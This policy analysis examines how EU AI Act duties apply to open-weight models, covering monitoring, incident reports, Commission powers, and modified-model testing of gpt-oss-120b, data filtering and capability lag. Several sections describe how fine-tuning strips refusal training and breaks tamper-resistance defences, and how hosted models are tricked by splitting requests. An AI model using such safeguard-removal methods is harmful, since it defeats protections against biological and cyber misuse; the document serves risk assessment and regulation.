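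Filters and refusal training, two of the safeguards that Samwald and colleagues list, don't reliably keep working once someone has downloaded the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data may protect for longer, because an attacker would have to teach the model what was left out. Staged access helps only until the final stage, when anyone can download the weights. After release, the developer can still publish tools that help others reduce the risk, though nobody has to use them.

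Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own risk levels by what a model can do and explains which risks it will accept. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people may bypass or switch off. Measure 4.2 then allows it to proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

Appendix 3.3 requires more thorough testing of a safeguard when the decision to release depends on it. A developer has much less to prove if it can show that its model would be acceptably safe without any safeguards. This is the simplest route to an open release, but it works only for models whose unrestricted abilities are modest enough.

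### Monitoring and incident reports without usage logs

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring after release, and most of its suggested methods don't need usage logs. A developer can collect feedback, reward people who find faults, support academic research, and look for signs of its model in software repositories, known malware and online forums. Samwald and colleagues also suggest analysing inputs and outputs, which a developer can do only if it hosts the model or gets data from someone who does. They suggest monitoring hidden reasoning only for models whose weights are not public.

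If the developer also runs a hosted version, it has to monitor the model there as well. This gives it some usage data, but the sample is likely to be biased. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to run a private copy instead, so the developer can't infer much about the most worrying uses from a lack of misuse on its hosted service.

Open weights help with outside scrutiny. Under Measure 3.5, a developer must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so. It must also give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. A developer that publishes only the safety-trained version would have to provide the less restricted one privately. It may also need to lend computing power to evaluators, such as universities, that cannot run the model themselves.

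The code and the Commission's guidelines seem to differ on when monitoring ends. In the code, Samwald and colleagues define it as lasting until the developer retires the model from the market. A developer that takes down its weights could then stop monitoring while thousands of copies remain in use. The Commission's guidelines count use as part of a model's life, which suggests that the duty to assess risks continues. A developer that stopped monitoring when it took down the weights would therefore be taking a legal risk.

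The deadlines for reporting incidents start only when the developer learns that its model was, or might have been, involved. Under Measure 9.3, the developer then has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. To find such incidents, signatories must follow sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users how to report problems.

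Developers of open-weight models can usually meet these deadlines, because the first report needs only what they know so far. The later analysis under Measure 9.2 is harder, because it should explain which outputs contributed to the incident, which inputs produced them and which safeguards failed. The attacker may have the only record of this. If the investigation stalls, the developer has to send an update at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures. If the fault is in copies the developer cannot change, it is unclear what would be enough to close the case.

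### When the duty to protect weights ends

Commitment 6 requires developers to protect a model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access until they make its weights public or securely delete them. Once the weights are public, the developer can therefore drop expensive controls for that model, such as encrypted storage, restricted data centres and background checks on staff. It still has to protect any successor it has not released.

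Another developer's release can also end the duty, because Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from a model weaker than one that anyone can download. If an older closed model were weaker than Kimi K3 in every respect, its developer could stop applying Commitment 6 to it. The strongest American models would still be covered, because K3 trailed them in the British and American tests.

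The comparison is less clear when each model is better at different things. An open-weight model could be better at programming but know less about biology. Samwald and colleagues do not say whether the open model has to be stronger in every dangerous field. A developer that compared only average scores could remove protection from a model that a thief would still want.

The other duties still apply when a stronger open model exists, but some can become lighter. Appendix 2 lets a developer compare its model with a "safe reference model". The developer may skip independent evaluation for a given risk if its model is no more capable than the reference model and there is no sign that it is riskier. A model that qualifies for every identified risk also needs no routine six-monthly report update. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have reached the market before the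 code was published in July 2025. The developer must also have detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights, and know of no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A strong open model from a company that has told the AI Office nothing therefore would not qualify, unless it reached the market before the code was published.

This comparison is less useful to a developer moving from hosted access to public weights. The developer may know everything about its hosted model, but it also knows that downloaders can remove the published version's safeguards. Appendix 2.2 rules out the comparison if known differences in safeguards could materially increase the risk.

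### What the Commission can demand once copies exist

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with the basic duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request mitigation once its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Article 101 allows it to fine providers that ignore a request.

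The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which *Article 93* allows the provider to offer its own mitigation commitments. Providers also have procedural rights, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These steps protect companies from hasty decisions, but they also allow more time for copies to spread if people are already downloading the model.

Mitigation, restriction and withdrawal can all work on a hosted model, but they don't affect copies of published weights that people have already downloaded. For published weights, mitigation means offering a corrected version, restriction could mean new licence terms or a block on downloads from the EU, and withdrawal means removing the files from the places the provider controls.

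The Act's definition of recall, in Article 3(16), was written for AI systems and covers getting a system back from the people who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can't do any of these things to a copy of the weights on a private disk. The provider can ask people to delete their copies, warn them of the danger and contact companies that host the model. Article 93 gives the Commission power over providers, so ordering a recall of released weights mostly means ordering the provider to try to get copies removed.

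The Commission's powers are therefore most useful before the weights are published. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It has an especially clear opportunity when a developer offers a hosted version first, because that version is already on the market and subject to Article 93. The Commission could ask the developer to continue the service but keep the weights private. It would have to act quickly, however, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 just before the powers took effect.

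### Whether equal duties amount to a stricter tier

Critics of these rules can argue that the same duties restrict open releases more than hosted models in practice. Suppose two models could give the same help to someone planning a cyberattack, and the risk would be unacceptable if anyone could use either model without safeguards. One developer keeps its model hosted, with filters and account checks that lower the risk enough to satisfy Measure 4.2. The other wants to publish its model's weights but has no safeguard that would survive release. Only the first developer can go ahead. For signatories, this is effectively a ban on publishing models above a certain level of ability.

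A defender of the rules can reply that open release only moves the work to an earlier stage. In Özcan and colleagues' reading, the code encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because monitoring is difficult afterward. Some later work also disappears, since the developer no longer has to guard the weights and can give evaluators access by publishing them. Its total workload may be no larger than that of a company running a hosted service.

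The reply is convincing about workload but does not address the objection about outcomes. Doing the work earlier helps only if that work can replace the filters and account checks. A model of modest ability does not need a replacement for them, so the developer can publish it after a thorough assessment. But paperwork cannot make up for safeguards that users can remove from a very capable model. The duties therefore allow hosted models to be more capable than open ones, even though both are in the same legal tier.

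This ceiling comes from applying the same standard of acceptable risk to models with different protection, not from a penalty for openness itself. It would rise if developers found safeguards that lasted after release. Its current level is uncertain because each signatory chooses its own risk levels under Measure 4.1. A cautious company could withhold a model that a bolder one would release, and both could claim to follow the code. How strict the rules are for open models will depend on how often the AI Office challenges those choices.

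The ceiling should also affect few companies. The chairs of the code's drafting groups said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The process was never meant for small developers publishing ordinary models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now enforce these duties, but developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Copies of an older open-weight model will therefore have circulated for years by the time its developer does work designed to be done before release.

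Several companies that have published weights, including Mistral AI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, are on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list, although the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear. Some of the best-known open-weight developers would therefore have to prove compliance another way if their models fall in the upper tier.

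The names of the open-weight models that developers have notified as presenting systemic risk do not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer has missed a deadline, won an exception or complied without announcing it.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The safety requests covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, while others covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies received the safety requests and about twenty received the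 copyright requests. She added that the Commission had also sent guidance on how external evaluations should work.

Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies had received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the requests to several Chinese firms were binding. Neither outlet names those firms or makes clear whether they had to answer questions about safety, copyright or both. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so some of the recipients probably do too, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

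Chinese developers also have reasons to avoid closer engagement with EU rules. None of the large ones signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined by early August, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. It argues that closer engagement could lead China to restrict sending advanced weights abroad, while staying away means higher compliance costs in Europe.

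etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) describes recall as a measure for extreme cases, and no recall of an open-weight model appears to be public. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. For a published model, it would not need the developer's permission to begin, because it could download the weights like anyone else.

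## Testing a model in the form its users could give it

If officials download a published model and test it, the result depends on which version they test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored above the roughly 20% that the company estimated for human experts.

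An open-weight model can behave differently once users remove its safeguards, and this is the best technical reason for putting such models in a higher tier. A test with the safeguards on shows what the model does for people who leave them on, which helps to predict accidents and casual misuse. But someone who downloads a model in order to misuse it has no reason to keep the safeguards. A regulator who tests only with the safeguards on could place a dangerous model in a tier meant for harmless ones.

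### How long trained refusals last

Refusal training is easy to undo with little damage to the model. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the altered model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some developers train models to resist this kind of change. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can undo current versions of that training in minutes with a few dozen examples.

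Researchers often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, software shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to do any of this, because somebody else already has. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of safeguard-free versions of gpt-oss that appeared after its release.

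Removing a model's refusals only gives users access to capabilities it already has. A regulator therefore needs to know both what the model can do when it no longer refuses and how much capability a skilled attacker could add through further training.

### How a modified-model test works

A modified-model test measures what a model can do after a capable user has altered it. The testers first describe that user. For gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. They assumed the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

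The testers then alter the model as such an attacker might. OpenAI made one version that no longer refused harmful requests. It also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, the two areas where it thought extra training might make the model seriously dangerous. The biology version could search the web, and the cybersecurity version could use a computer terminal with standard security tools. OpenAI published none of these versions.

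Next, the testers choose what to compare the results with. Scores from human experts help show whether the model has reached a dangerous level of skill. Scores from other open-weight models show whether the release would give people something they cannot already download. OpenAI also compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its danger threshold.

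The testers also need a rule for passing. Under OpenAI's company policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: could an attacker train gpt-oss-120b up to High in biology or cybersecurity, and would its release significantly advance what open models can do in biology? OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also answered no to the second question.

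### What OpenAI found

| Test | Modified gpt-oss-120b | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Above the expert estimate of about 20% | About level with three rival open-weight models |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) | About level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the expert score of 54% | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1, behind o3 |
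| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below a strong expert's score of 36.4% | Ahead of the open-weight rivals, behind o3 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same as before modification | Three percentage points behind o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0% | o3 also scored 0% |

Modification helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and having a browser. Neither change made much difference in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and the browser rarely turned up anything useful. The model failed there for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early. A test with safeguards on can therefore greatly underestimate what a modified model can do in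 one field and be nearly right in another, and a regulator cannot know which without also testing the modified model.

The answer to the second question depended more on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, found that the modified gpt-oss-120b generally did better. During the testing, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI ran more comparisons, found these models competitive with its modified model, and concluded that the modified model would not significantly advance the state of the art. The two releases therefore made it easier to approve gpt-oss-120b for release, although its own abilities had not changed.

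Özcan and colleagues object to this shifting baseline. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a high level. Comparing a model with its rivals helps to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. But a regulator sorting models into tiers also needs a fixed limit.

### How much a pass proves

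A modified-model test can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had pushed gpt-oss-120b to High, they would have proved it dangerous. Their failure to do so shows only that these methods, with this budget, were not enough. They admit that their specialist training data was limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the material OpenAI had filtered out.

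OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss-120b, so it probably underestimated them. This weakness strengthens the study's conclusion, because with equal training gpt-oss-120b would probably have looked like less of an advance.

OpenAI also had outsiders check the method. It showed a draft and some unpublished details to SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, but it refused to run its models with stronger supporting software in every evaluation because it expected little gain. Özcan and colleagues say that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. That overlooks the reviewers' scrutiny, but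 it is correct in the sense that nobody outside the company could have stopped the release.

Results like these also go out of date. No model in OpenAI's 2025 tests could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed one in the British and American institutes' exercise. The exercises differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a regulator shouldn't rely much on an older model's pass when judging a newer one.

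Few developers report tests of this kind. In a review published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a report on modified versions. Six of the ten mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training against tampering. Developers may have done safety work that they didn't report, but regulators can't check it without documentation.

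The review lists 16 unsolved technical problems, and several of them affect how far a regulator can trust a test. Results change with the settings of the attack, and a defence that holds against one kind of alteration can fail against another. Most studies test only fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards. No set of tests covers every kind of change. If a law required a modified-model test without specifying how strong the attack must be, a developer could choose a weak one and pass.

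### Training a model to resist alteration

If a safeguard still worked after users modified the model, the modified model would be less capable of harm and could go in a lower tier. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have rated the available methods for managing the risks of open-weight models, though they call their ratings best guesses. They consider two methods among the most important: selecting the training data to reduce the risk, and auditing with full access to the model to measure it. Several of the institute's researchers worked on the main study supporting data selection, so they have a stake in that method.

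Other methods are meant to make dangerous material unusable after a model has learned it. In circuit breaking, for example, developers train the model so that text about a forbidden subject disrupts its internal processing. Casper and colleagues find that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but other teams usually break even the best ones within several hundred steps. Models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose some general knowledge and fluency.

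*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these methods are weak because late training rarely changes a model's underlying knowledge. It mostly suppresses that knowledge, and further training restores it. In the paper's tests, even further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched each document for terms from a list, and in one version of the method, a smaller model classified some of the flagged documents to determine which to remove. This filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

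The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on the biology questions. When the questions didn't list answers to compare, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge.

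The ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about 34 chip-hours, a tiny part of the budget that OpenAI had assumed for its attacker. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since a research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Nobody has established how much protection the expense of data gives, and a well-funded attacker could pay for the data.

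Filtering also gives little protection when the user can supply the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered the biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, so the two defences work better together, but no combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right text may need little help from a model. This is reasonable for simple facts but less convincing for a long project, where the model could help combine many sources and correct mistakes.

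The results may not carry over to larger models or to other dangers. The test models were weak even for their size, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Filtering seems to work better against precise scientific knowledge than against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or obeying harmful requests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems. The question matters for models like Kimi K3, whose most worrying test results so far are in cybersecurity.

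OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It filtered the training data for gpt-oss-120b and cut several sources of biology text by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. Half of a very large collection may still be enough to learn from. Without tests of the finished model, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the filtered knowledge.

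### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering has a commercial drawback, because a model that knows no virology is of little use to a vaccine laboratory. A developer could train one model with the material and another without it, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run. The work is a collaboration between AE Studio, a software and safety research company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

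The method adds a separate module to a model for each sensitive subject. Training directs what the model learns from virology text, for example, into the virology module. The developer can later switch that module off or delete it, and could publish the weights without it while offering the complete model only to approved laboratories through a hosted service.

AE Studio reports that, in an early test on a very small model trained on children's stories, switching off a topic worked about as well as training a model without it. The researchers then trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. A simpler approach, training a model on filtered data and then adding the sensitive knowledge in a removable part, was also competitive.

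AE Studio (2026) claims in a press release that the removed knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The company has an interest in this result. It tested only models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the full Kimi K3 is more than 500 times as large. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in its own products and is unsure whether it ever will.

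Even if the method works at full size, removing a module can at best have the same effect as never training the model on the material. A user could presumably then supply the missing text, as in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. Modules might make safer open releases affordable, but a modified version of the published model would still need to be tested.

### Closed models also fail

A developer of open-weight models could object that this approach is unfair. People also talk closed models into giving forbidden answers, thieves could steal the weights, and customers can sometimes weaken safeguards through hosted fine-tuning. If these things happen, testing a closed model with its safeguards on also understates the risk.

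The objection is partly right, and OpenAI's study supports it. For the biology comparisons, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a rough upper limit on what attackers could get from the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces. Casper and colleagues also cite several successful attacks through hosted fine-tuning. A regulator that assumed a provider's safeguards always work would classify closed models too leniently.

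But a provider keeps control of a hosted model when a safeguard fails, so it can still limit the damage. It may also notice when someone tries the same attack hundreds of times, which makes repeated attempts risky. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. Someone with a private copy can practise on their own machines for as long as they like, and risks discovery only when they use the finished attack.

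Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads open ones. Keeping weights private therefore only makes it less likely that outsiders get this freedom, and how much less likely depends on the provider's security. A company that guards its weights carelessly shouldn't get much credit for keeping them private.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the results should determine whether open models are more dangerous. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from stricter rules for open ones, but his proposal would also apply to its own models. The proposal doesn't specify what the tests should count, which could determine whether open models are judged more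 dangerous.

### Which ability should decide the tier

The evidence supports classing open-weight and closed models differently. A regulator should class an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards, after a serious attempt to modify it. The regulator should class a closed model by what users can get from it while the provider maintains its safeguards, allowing for successful attacks and theft of the model.

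OpenAI already works in roughly this way. A few weeks before it released gpt-oss-120b, it launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that it treated as having High capability in biology. Its policy allows such a product if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether the model would stay below High after an attacker had altered it. The two products had to meet different tests because OpenAI would keep control of only the hosted one.

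The European Commission, by contrast, disregards safeguards when it classifies models. If it used two measures, it would classify open and closed models of equal ability differently. There would also be more room for error, because officials would have to judge how good each provider's safeguards are and check that they stay effective. The Commission's single measure is simpler and harder for a provider to dispute.

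Under this approach, a developer could release an open model in a low tier if a thorough attack could not make it dangerous. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could also lower a model's tier, provided the protection holds up in the test. Filters and trained refusals would not lower an open model's tier.

The cost of testing could be a problem for small developers, since few have OpenAI's staff or equipment. A regulator could begin with a cheap test of a version that doesn't refuse and require the full attack only if the result comes near a danger level. Weak models would then need little testing. The rules built on this test can settle the details, but if a developer first hosts a model and later publishes it, the regulator needs the result of the stricter test before the day of release, when the stricter measure begins to apply.

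## Estimating the harm an irreversible release adds

A modified-model test shows what an attacker could do with a released model, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, the harm the release itself adds. To estimate that risk, a regulator has to know what attackers can already do, how well their targets can defend themselves, and how soon somebody else would publish an equally capable model.

### What the marginal-risk framework was meant to correct

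In October 2023, MIT researchers published a study of what someone could learn from open language models about making pandemic pathogens. They told policymakers that preventing the spread of model weights appeared to be necessary. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the MIT team did not compare the models' information with what anyone could find online. RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI later made that comparison. Neither found that people using a language model did significantly better than people using only the internet. These results show why the comparison is needed, but both experiments date from early 2024 or before, when models were much weaker, so they are poor evidence about Kimi K3.

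In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the full paper behind that summary, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing the misuse of open models, to prevent such omissions. They checked seven earlier studies against the steps, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and judged six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show on its own that open release increased it.

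### The six steps, applied to software flaws

One of the paper's worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to search other software for security flaws.

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here they range from lone hackers to governments. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different cyber threats together, although writing malware, for example, needs an assessment of its own.
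2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until it breaks. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw and defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Companies can run the same tools on their own products first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose everything.
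4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since a provider cannot easily distinguish an attacker looking for flaws from a company checking its own code.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Language models had already helped a fuzzer to test more of a program's code, and Google was using them to explain what malware does.
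6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that open models added little risk in this field. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the same steps led to the opposite conclusion. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open image models let unskilled people make pictures of a particular person, and many run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop those models from spreading and saw more hope in acting against versions tailored for this abuse and against the images themselves.

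Restricting all open models in 2024 would therefore have been a poor response to both problems, because the models added little to one and were already widely available for the other.

The assumptions in the sixth step can become outdated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 result for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each. Turning a known flaw into an attack is a different threat from finding an unknown one, and a closed model might have done the same. But the result is a good reason to doubt that the balance between attack and defence has stayed the same as models have improved, and to repeat the 2024 assessment.

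Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge limits that no update would fix. Their steps do not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the cost of not releasing. They cover only known kinds of misuse, but the main worry about an irreversible release is that testers have missed something.

### How soon open models catch up

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It is a rough estimate of how long a dangerous ability would stay out of public hands if the leading developers kept their weights private.

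Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, using an index that combines results from many tests. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not clearly better. They resampled the test results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold is generous to open models. When the researchers required an open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

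Epoch AI thinks even its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so the comparison leaves them out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks like the one Kimi K3 faced. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, trailed by less on the short tasks than on the network attacks, but AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer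 of them. CAISI, its American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the best closed American models.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | The best available each day | The latest leader that was not clearly better | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
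| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The leaders 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was slightly longer in 2026 than its three-month average for 2023 to late 2025, while AISI found the cyber gap narrowing. Epoch AI's newer cyber estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests. AISI also warns that two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that it has seen. Open developers may take longer to match those jumps than earlier ones.

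Equally able models can also differ in danger if one is cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro was the weaker attacker in that exercise, but someone with a fixed budget could run it about 70 times as often.

### Turning irreversibility into a calculation

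How much harm irreversibility adds depends on how long a mistake would matter. Suppose a developer can either publish a model's weights or offer the same model as a hosted service, and its tests have missed something dangerous. If the model is hosted, the harm continues until the provider discovers the problem and withdraws the model. With public weights, the harm continues, but the release stops adding to it once somebody else would have published a comparable model anyway or defenders have dealt with the danger.

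An illustrative formula for the difference is:

Added harm = p × h × (T_open − T_closed)

Here p is the chance that the model has a danger nobody detected before release, and h is the harm that danger would cause each month. T_closed is the number of months until the provider of a hosted model would withdraw it. T_open is the number of months until a comparable open model would exist anyway or defences would catch up, whichever comes first.

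In this invented example, p is 0.1 and h is 100 units of harm a month. The units could measure any kind of harm, such as stolen money or days of hospital disruption. If the provider would withdraw a hosted model after one month and a comparable open model would appear after four, the added harm is 0.1 × 100 × (4 − 1) = 30 units. If no comparable open model would appear for 24 months, the added harm is 0.1 × 100 × (24 − 1) = 230 units.

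| Months until a comparable open model or a defence | Added harm if a provider would withdraw after 1 month | Added harm if a provider would withdraw after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 7 | 60 | 40 |
| 24 | 230 | 210 |

The provider's speed matters a great deal in the top row but hardly at all in the bottom row. If a provider would take three months to notice a danger and a rival's open model would arrive after four, keeping the weights private gains only one month. If the provider would take longer than the rival, the formula gives a negative number, which a sensible regulator would treat as zero.

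The value of p is the hardest to know. A modified-model test can lower it by finding dangers before release, but cannot bring it to zero. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may not realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until it has been released and misused. Halving p would halve every figure in the table, so better testing helps most when T_open is long.

The formula also uses the same monthly harm for both kinds of release, which understates the harm an open release adds. Some of a hosted model's safeguards would presumably work until the provider withdrew the model. If they cut the monthly harm from 100 to 20, the hosted model's expected harm over its one month would fall from 10 units to 2. With a T_open of four months, the open release would still cause an expected 40, so the added harm would rise from 30 to 38.

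The published lag is a reasonable first guess at T_open for a developer whose closed model leads the field, but a poor one for a developer that already publishes its models, because the nearest rival may be another open model. In Epoch AI's data, Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.9, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with 151.6, so T_open for GLM-5.1 was at most 13 days on that index. In cyber, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in the British and American institutes' network exercise, and Kimi K3's weights were public within two months of GLM-5.2's release. A strict tier for either GLM model alone would have gained very little time.

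T_open also depends on the type of danger. Defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, though their customers may be slow to install the update. A new vaccine takes far longer to develop. If two models were equally far ahead of their open rivals, releasing the one with dangerous biological abilities would probably call for more caution, because defences would be less likely to end the danger early.

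### Why restraint elsewhere makes each release matter more

An irreversible release adds more harm when other releases are effectively restrained. A single release makes little difference after a few months if rivals publish freely. But if laws or company policies would otherwise keep comparable weights private for two years, that release makes dangerous capabilities publicly available for most of that time.

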